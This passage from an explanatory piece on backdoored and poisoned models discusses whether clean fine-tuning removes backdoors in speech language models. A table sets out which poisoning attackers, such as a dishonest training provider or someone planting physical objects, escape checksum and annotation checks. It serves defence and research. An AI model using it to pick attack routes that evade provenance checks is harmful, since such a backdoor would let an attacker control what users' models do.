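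Whether a backdoor survives clean training probably also depends on the kind of output. Fortier and colleagues took encoders from poisoned speech language models and trained the other parts on clean data. The backdoors for transcription, gender and age disappeared, but the one for emotion still succeeded 63.5% of the time. The group's other account of these experiments gives 99.9% for emotion, with identical figures for transcription. They suggest that clean training corrects a false transcript because it conflicts with the recording, while "angry" is a plausible answer for many clips. A false pose also conflicts with the image, so by this reasoning clean training should remove the attacker's offset. This doesn't explain why the correct pose failed to return.

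All of these explanations are uncertain. Qwen2.5-Omni had the same type of backdoor as Whisper and was scored the same way, yet much of its backdoor survived fine-tuning on VoxPopuli.

### What checks on origin and annotations can stop

Since repair is unreliable, it matters where data and weights come from. A developer can compare a downloaded file with the original release, usually through a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers can also check the annotations. Each check stops only certain attackers:

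| Attacker | Does comparison with the original release help? | Does annotation review help? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes an altered copy of a public dataset | Yes | Only if the annotations are false |
| Contributes samples to a shared dataset | No, the poison is in the original | Only if the annotations are false |
| Places an object where a data-collection vehicle will pass | No, the recording is genuine | No |
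| Publishes an altered copy of a trained model | Yes | No |
| Trains or fine-tunes the model for the victim | No, the original model has the backdoor | No, the attacker can add poison after the review |

Users could stop the attack by Yun and colleagues by comparing the altered encoder's checksum with that of the developer's own release. This check would fail against a dishonest provider, one of the attackers assumed in *You Are the Trigger*, because the provider's official model would contain the backdoor.

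Limiting how much data each contributor may supply would help little, since Xiang and colleagues needed only 15 poisoned point clouds. Records of who supplied each example, and where and when it was recorded, are more useful once someone has found a suspicious one. A reviewer who notices a strange object on one car can check every frame from the same street or contributor. If training was outsourced, the developer's remaining option is to retrain the model on reviewed data, which gives up the savings from outsourcing.
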